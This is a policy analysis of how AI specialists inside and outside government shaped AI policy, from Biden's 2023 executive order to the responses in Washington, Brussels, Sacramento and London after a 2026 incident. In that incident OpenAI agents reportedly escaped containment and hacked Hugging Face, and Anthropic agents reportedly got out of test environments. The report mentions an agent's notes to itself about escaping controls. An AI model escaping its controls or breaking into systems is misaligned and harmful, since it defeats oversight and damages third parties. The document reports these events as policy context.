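President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first broad American order on AI safety, on 30 October 2023. Its strictest section applied to developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. They had to tell the government about the training and share the results of safety tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950.

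Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work, and Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, had a large part in it. Buchanan had come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Jason Matheny founded in 2019. Matheny also worked in Biden's White House, then left in 2022 to run the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the government.

In December 2023 Politico reported that Matheny and a RAND colleague, Jeff Alstott, had helped draft the order, and RAND confirmed it. Alstott had also worked in Biden's White House. Earlier that year, RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI. RAND said government agencies had asked for its analysis.

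People inside the government and just outside it therefore wrote the order, and the outsiders had recently held government posts. That fits the contact form of the insider claim very well. But Biden also wanted an order. His aides told the Associated Press that he had ordered them to treat AI as urgent, and in July 2023 he had already obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies. The specialists' influence is more plausible on the reporting threshold, a detail few presidents would think of.

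It was also not a plan officials had kept ready. ChatGPT had come out eleven months earlier, so the White House had time to consult widely and build on a risk management guide that NIST had published in January. Officials had far more time than Johnson's advisers did in August 1964.

### What outlasted the order

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as his party's platform had promised. Three days later he gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for American dominance in AI. They published the AI Action Plan on 23 July, under the names of Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios; his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, David Sacks; and the acting national security adviser, Marco Rubio.

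The main staff drafter of the Action Plan was Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had been writing a newsletter on AI. Ball joined the White House science office in April 2025, after Trump had set the plan's direction, and left in August. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* had reported that Trump allies, some of them at the America First Policy Institute, were drafting an AI order that called for a review of "burdensome regulations" and for industry-led bodies to evaluate models. Trump himself disliked regulation, so the Action Plan's similar stance doesn't show that anyone used the allies' draft.

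Parts of Biden's policy survived the revocation. The testing institute kept working under its new name, and the Action Plan gave it the job of evaluating advanced models for national security risks. The plan also kept NIST's guide, minus its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and supported screening synthetic DNA orders. Federal agencies kept the chief AI officers Biden had told them to appoint.

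The duty to report large training runs, which was the part with legal force, did not survive. Some companies and Republicans had objected to it from the start. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but never finished it.

The institute lasted partly because it belonged to an established agency, had staff to defend it and threatened nobody. Developers wanted one federal office to deal with, and dozens of companies and groups had asked Congress to make the institute permanent. But the staff did not protect their leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on Biden's order and then run the institute, left in February 2025. Trump's appointees could use the institute for their own purposes, much as John Ashcroft's Justice Department had used Clinton's old surveillance proposals.

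### The American testing centre when the crisis broke

CAISI lacked stable leadership by the summer of 2026. In April the administration had hired a director and fired him within days; 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) identifies him as Collin Burns. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, just as the break-in was becoming public. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. He was still doing both jobs in November.

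By then, other people mostly ran AI policy. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, as the "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, directing the departments that worked on AI. Wiles was a campaign manager by profession. So the United States had AI specialists in government when the crisis began, but they had no permanent director, and the person the president listened to was not one of them.

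### Washington's response

The White House first responded by monitoring the incident, as Revell (2026) reported on 23 July in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Over the next few months, the White House produced a testing framework, an agreement with companies and a task force.

The framework is the best American candidate for a plan prepared by officials. On 2 June, seven weeks before the break-in became public, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated this as a sharp change of policy. But the order was voluntary for developers, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that it gave the government no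 authority to block a release.

In August an official told CBS News that the administration had finished the framework for carrying out the order (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). CBS News reported the following month that the White House had still not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Officials had begun this work before the crisis and would probably have finished it anyway. The break-in may have made them hurry or changed the framework's contents, but outsiders can't tell because the text is secret and its drafters haven't been identified.

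The agreement with companies has a better-documented origin. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Mike Johnson, the House speaker, who sat next to each other at a White House dinner for Xi Jinping in late September. Zuckerberg discussed the idea with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and then circulated a draft. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped to shape the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Trump signed the agreement over lunch with the executives on 29 September, about a week after the dinner.

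The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies' main promises are to adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon came to lunch but didn't sign. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", set no penalties or deadlines.

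The new text was assembled from existing ideas, which fits the circulation argument. Since the Enron scandal, American law has required large companies to treat their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Researchers had been proposing outside audits of AI for years, and some of the signatories were already doing part of what they promised.

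Zuckerberg also had a contact in government, as the contact form of the claim requires, since Johnson was in office when the crisis broke and helped Trump announce the result. But Zuckerberg had written nothing beforehand, so the accord doesn't count as a prepared idea. The seating recalls the dinner that led Martin Anderson to Nixon and the flight that led Paul Ellwood to Nixon's health department, but it probably mattered less, because the head of Meta could have reached the president without it. As far as is publicly known, the specialists at the Commerce Department had no part in the accord, and the companies that needed oversight wrote much of the oversight plan.

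On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. It would report to Trump and Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Clayton, its leader, is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knew a good deal about company audits. The other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Most of them were already senior officials whom Trump had appointed for other reasons.

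The specialists moved closer to the White House only after this. On 12 October The Information reported a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to work under Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

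Critics told the Associated Press that the move could let the White House soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others thought it might bring the centre more attention and money, and both could be right. The centre had already stopped publishing its safety evaluations by August, when members of Congress began asking why. Wiles has since left as chief of staff, so officials who moved to be near her operation now have to deal with someone else.

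At a meeting on 3 December, two months after the lunch, the six companies agreed to deadlines under the accord. They would hire auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. Choosing those standards will take technical knowledge, so the centre's staff will have a second chance to influence the policy if anyone asks for their advice.

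### Brussels, Sacramento and London

Brussels was the only capital with a detailed law ready to use. The EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act allowed the Commission to enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, which happened to be about two weeks after the break-in.

People in several institutions wrote those rules. The Commission's original 2021 draft had almost nothing on general-purpose models. National governments and the European Parliament added rules for them, the Parliament after ChatGPT had made the gap obvious. The AI Office then invited outside academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of a code of practice that explains how developers can comply. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025.

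By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, since Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the law Europe had prepared was written for other problems and doesn't cover the first serious crisis it was needed for.

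The Commission's inquiries show the value of having rules and trained staff in place before a crisis. But they are an example of using a law rather than adopting one, because the EU had made the political decision two years earlier.

California had also prepared, after a first attempt failed. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a group outside government, co-sponsored it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of academics for advice. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law from Scott Wiener, the state senator who had also introduced SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

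After the break-in, state officials relied mainly on lawsuits and older powers. In August fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left for itself about escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). On 16 November California sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 may have made little difference here, because the bill's main duties concerned mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, far more than the Hugging Face attack is known to have caused.

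Britain had the specialists but has not so far passed such a law, even after the break-in. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but its ministers repeatedly put off the bill. This is some evidence against the insider claim, because the British institute was larger and more stable than the American one and had someone close to the prime minister. However, its staff mainly produce tests, and they may never have had a bill of their own to propose.

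### Bills that Congress has not passed

No government is known to have responded to the break-in by adopting a complete text written beforehand. The June order comes closest, but Trump had signed it before the break-in.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have made developers submit advanced models to tests at the Energy Department before release. It had not become law when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. The two senators were well placed and had their own staff, a finished text and a suitable crisis, but they still did not get their way. Trump's opposition is the most likely reason. On the day of the accord, he said he would never stifle the technology's growth.

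Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, after the break-in. It went much further and would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Both sponsors belonged to the minority in Congress, and the president, who had just promised the industry freedom, was unlikely to sign it. Since the Democrats won the November midterm elections, Casar has called for the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI systems that build better AI systems.

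## Ways to place AI expertise in government, compared

When the Hugging Face break-in became public, the American government employed AI specialists, but the head of Meta circulated the draft of the accord that followed. An organisation that wants its specialists to have more influence next time can help them get career posts or political appointments, or pay for them to spend a year in a government office. It can also employ them outside government and rely on an official to pass on their proposals.

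### Career posts and political appointments

A career post costs an outside organisation very little because the government pays the salary. The holder may also stay for decades. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office now employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds.

American federal agencies take 98 days on average to hire someone (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025, *Getting Your Foot in the Door*). Trump signed the accord about ten weeks after the break-in became public, so a specialist who applied on the day of the news would typically have started a month too late. Career officials also tend to be further from the decision, as Kingdon's interviews suggested.

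Appointees have better access but leave sooner. Those who need Senate confirmation have usually stayed about two years, and some recent AI officials have stayed for much less. Chris Fall resigned from the American testing centre after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, notes that nobody gave a reason. But a short stay can be enough. Dean Ball spent only about four months in the White House before joining the Foundation for American Innovation, but he arrived when the AI Action Plan still had to be written.

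Trump's Super Intelligence Force is another such opening now. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Its leader, Jay Clayton, is a lawyer, so other people will probably write the technical parts. An outside organisation can suggest names to him but can't appoint anyone.

### Fellowships and secondments

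A fellowship puts a specialist in a government office for a fixed period, and an outside body usually pays. In a secondment, an employer lends one of its own staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs the largest American programme for AI. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the programme's terms. TechCongress is older and places technologists only in Congress, on terms set out in its *the Congressional innovation Fellowship*. Talos Network runs the main European programme. Britain's scheme, described in the UK government's *UK’s best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, recruits people to build software rather than to advise on policy.

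| Programme | Size | Pay or cost | Stay | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Horizon Fellowship** | Over 100 fellows and alumni | $78,000 for juniors, $130,000 for fellows, $190,000 or more for seniors | 6 months for juniors, 12 for others; renewable | Agencies, Congress and think tanks (juniors only think tanks) |
| **TechCongress** | 15 fellows in 2026 | $78,000 a year, paid monthly | 10 months | Congressional offices and committees |
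| **Talos** | About 50 trainees a year, some of whom get placements | €20,000 per junior placement, €50,000 per senior one | 6 months for juniors, 12 for seniors | Mostly think tanks, some public bodies |
| **Open-Source AI Fellowship** | A small national cohort | $1 million in total, from Meta | 12 months | British government |

Horizon pays an ordinary fellow about $150,000 for a year, including stipends for benefits and training but excluding its own overheads. Its normal process is slow. Candidates for 2027 applied by August 2026, and most will start work the following summer. Horizon therefore added a faster programme for experienced people (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). It pays $170,000 or more and places people in executive branch offices as soon as possible. Applications closed on 22 July, within days of the break-in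 becoming public, though Horizon had announced the programme earlier.

Fellows can get close to decisions. TechCongress fellows report to a senior staff member and help prepare hearings and write legislation. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) describes one, Victoria Houed, who applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. But a host can give a fellow routine work, and the programmes publish much more about where fellows work than about what changed because of them.

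They also count success differently. Horizon says over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government jobs. Talos says 58 of its 83 alumni (70 per cent) do work that contributes directly to AI policy and safety, including at think tanks. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts only fellows who had become full-time congressional staff, 35 of 130 (27 per cent). Two of the five newest staffers handle export controls, one for Senator Cynthia Lummis and the other for the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

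Many of these people might have entered government anyway. Linos and colleagues tried to estimate how many by following 2,141 fellows and non-participating finalists from four American fellowships, none of them about AI. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job the year after the fellowship, and a smaller difference lasted for at least eight years. Yet 57 per cent of the finalists also worked in government at some point, so not every graduate who works there does so because of the programme. The researchers adjusted for differences in the two groups' earlier careers, but the programmes may still have picked the people most likely to stay in government.

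A reader of Talos's funding appeal asked whether its fellows do more to reduce the risk from AI than the people who would otherwise have got the jobs. Career records can't show whether they do.

### Experts outside with a contact inside

An expert at a research institute can publish freely, work with both parties and keep the same job when the president changes. The number of these experts in Washington is growing. GovAI (2026), a research organisation long based in Britain, has opened a permanent Washington office and hopes to expand its American policy team from five people to dozens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces fellows who will develop policy proposals from ideas such as better tests for AI models that the government uses.

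RAND had this kind of access when it helped with Biden's executive order. Its head, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had also "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. But most of the people Matheny knew in that White House left with Biden. An outside expert who stays in post for decades may still lose access when a contact leaves.

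### The chance that someone is still there

A simple calculation shows how much turnover matters. Suppose crises come at random, at an average rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years. An official leaves at a rate of 0.5 a year, which means an average stay of two years. The chance that the next crisis comes before she leaves is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

An organisation might try to improve on this by placing four such officials. If each has a 71 per cent chance of being gone when the crisis comes, the chance that at least one remains is less than 74 per cent. It would be 74 per cent if the four chances were independent, but all four officials are waiting for the same crisis, and a late one makes each of them more likely to have left.

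The correct method follows the departures one at a time. While all four are in post, somebody leaves at a rate of 2 a year, so the chance that a departure comes before the crisis is 2/2.2. With three left it is 1.5/1.7, and so on. The chance that all four leave before the crisis is

(2/2.2) × (1.5/1.7) × (1/1.2) × (0.5/0.7) ≈ 48%

That leaves a 52 per cent chance that at least one is still there.

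One post that an organisation can keep refilling is more reliable than four people whom nobody replaces. If a post falls vacant after two years on average and takes six months to refill, someone holds it for 2 years out of every 2.5, or 80 per cent of the time. The holder may be new, however. On the same assumptions, the chance that someone with at least six months' experience holds the post when a crisis comes is about 62 per cent.

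A fellow on a single fixed-term placement is unlikely to be in government when a crisis comes. The chance is 18 per cent for a one-year placement and about 10 per cent for a six-month one. Keeping one Horizon fellow in post continuously would cost about $750,000 per crisis, at $150,000 a year for five years.

These calculations assume that people leave independently, but a change of government can remove several officials at once. If half of each official's risk of leaving comes from changes of government, which happen every four years on average and remove all four officials together, each official still has a 29 per cent chance of being there when the crisis comes. But the chance that at least one of the four remains falls from 52 to 41 per cent. Hiring more such officials hardly helps, because the government changes before the crisis 56 per cent of the time, which limits the chance to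 44 per cent however many there are. A post that is refilled when someone leaves can also depend on who governs. If only one party will fill it, and that party governs half the time, the post is occupied about 40 per cent of the time rather than 80.

The rates are invented, and people inside government can still be ignored. Martin Cetron, for example, was in his post at the CDC when the government bypassed him to close the border. Still, by this arithmetic, it is better to spread people across both parties and the career service, so that one election can't remove them all.

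Even this may not be enough. In June 2026 the acting director of national intelligence removed about 50 career and political staff in less than a week (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). Staff on loan apparently went back to their own agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*). Ending a secondment is easy because nobody has to be fired. Clayton now runs the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as well as the AI task force.

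### Objections to funded placements

The best-known criticism appeared in *Politico* in October 2023. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had funded RAND's AI work, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It warned that the fellows were pushing the risk of an AI apocalypse to the top of the agenda at the expense of other concerns, possibly benefiting AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023), writing in *Fortune*, called the influence covert.

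A spokesman for Open Philanthropy replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon and denied that it had a say in choosing or placing fellows, according to The New American. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that hosts direct the fellows' work. It also says it does not screen applicants for ideology. These replies address the charge that donors give orders. They are less convincing about selection, since a donor worried about AI gets much of what it wants by paying for more AI specialists. But some fellows disagree with the donors and have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation.

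The Examiner's most specific example is Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped. Banks already favoured a hard line on China, and Congress left the measure out of that year's final defence act, so the case is weak evidence of the donors' power.

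Better disclosure of donors would settle some of this. Horizon says its donors span the political spectrum, but Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists 2024 grants of $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage funds for other donors and don't have to name them publicly. TechCongress says no funder provides more than 20 per cent of its budget. Talos has depended mostly on one American donor, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), and says some European governments can't accept staff paid for in this way. In July 2026 it won a $129,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) programme, but that donor isn't European either.

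Another concern is that industry funding may bias the experts it pays for. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, told the Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" through Horizon. That criticism fits Horizon poorly, because some of its fellows have worked on export controls, which the chipmaker Nvidia has opposed. The concern applies better to Britain's fellowship, where Meta's grant pays for experts who build government tools with open models such as Meta's own Llama. CMS's *UK deploys AI experts to upgrade public services and boost national security* (2026) notes that the government will own whatever the fellows build. Ownership protects the government's data, but fellows who spend a year working with one company's models may keep recommending them.

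People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American testing institute, later joined Anthropic. A ban on such moves would deter many good candidates from government jobs, since AI companies employ most of the people with the relevant skills. A waiting period before former officials can lobby old colleagues, and a rule against officials handling a former employer's business, would deter fewer of them.

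Pay is part of the reason. The ordinary American federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Outside funding narrows the gap temporarily, but it can also make people harder to keep. Horizon's fast programme pays senior fellows at least $250,000, so they may earn more than their government supervisors and would take a pay cut to stay permanently.

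Specialists inside government may also stop saying what they think. ABC News reports that two former officials who described the American testing centre's new ties to the White House asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Fellows can speak more freely once their year is over, but most hope for another job in policy and have reason not to embarrass the offices that hosted them. This is a good argument for having some experts who never join government.

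Fellows can face political hostility because of their donors. Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a run of attacks on the movement by Trump officials in September 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a member of Clayton's task force, called its ideology "dangerous". Horizon has tried to avoid taking sides. It has placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and the Heritage Foundation has recruited some too. That may help more with a Republican senator who knows a fellow personally than with an official who knows only who funded the fellowship.

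The last objection is that voters did not choose these fellows and usually don't know who pays them. Their defenders can say that an elected member decides whether to use their advice, and that without them Congress would depend more on lobbyists for technical help. Both points are true, but they are also arguments for Congress to pay for its own experts, as it did until it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, told Roll Call that the expertise "needs to live in-house". The government runs some programmes itself, including the U.S. Digital Corps, which has fellows at more than a dozen agencies, but these are also vulnerable to politics. In February 2025 Trump ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellows Program, one of the four that Linos and colleagues studied.

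### What a placement needs besides a person

A specialist in the right office can still lack a draft that is ready to sign. A usable order on dangerous AI agents would have to cite the law that authorises it, define the models it covers, name the agency in charge and identify the source of funding. Career officials can ask their department's lawyers to help draft one, though often only after a minister has shown interest. Congressional fellows can use Congress's professional drafters. An appointee may have the authority to get a text written but only a few months to do it, and so benefits most from a draft that somebody else has finished. Outside experts have the time to write one, but they must hire their own lawyers.

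The text then has to get past other departments. In Washington the budget office circulates a draft executive order to the agencies it affects, and the Justice Department checks that it is legal. The European Commission consults its own departments in a similar way. Career officials know who will object and can often resolve the objections beforehand, while an appointee close to the president can overrule the objectors. A fellow would struggle to do either and may leave before the process ends. After Biden's order, the Commerce Department took more than ten months just to propose its rule on reporting large training runs, longer than a TechCongress fellowship lasts. An outside expert can't attend the meetings and needs a contact who will defend the text there.

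A plan that depends on other countries also needs people in their capitals who want something similar. Fellowships are mostly national, and both TechCongress and Horizon's fast programme normally require American citizenship. Talos alumni work at the EU's AI Office, the British institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, so an American fellow could find a European counterpart among them. Career officials can build such relationships over years through the government institutes, but an appointee who stays for four months will have to rely on theirs. Outside experts have the most freedom to work across borders. GovAI can discuss the same draft in London and Washington, and academics can talk to Chinese researchers whom an official with a security clearance might need permission to meet.
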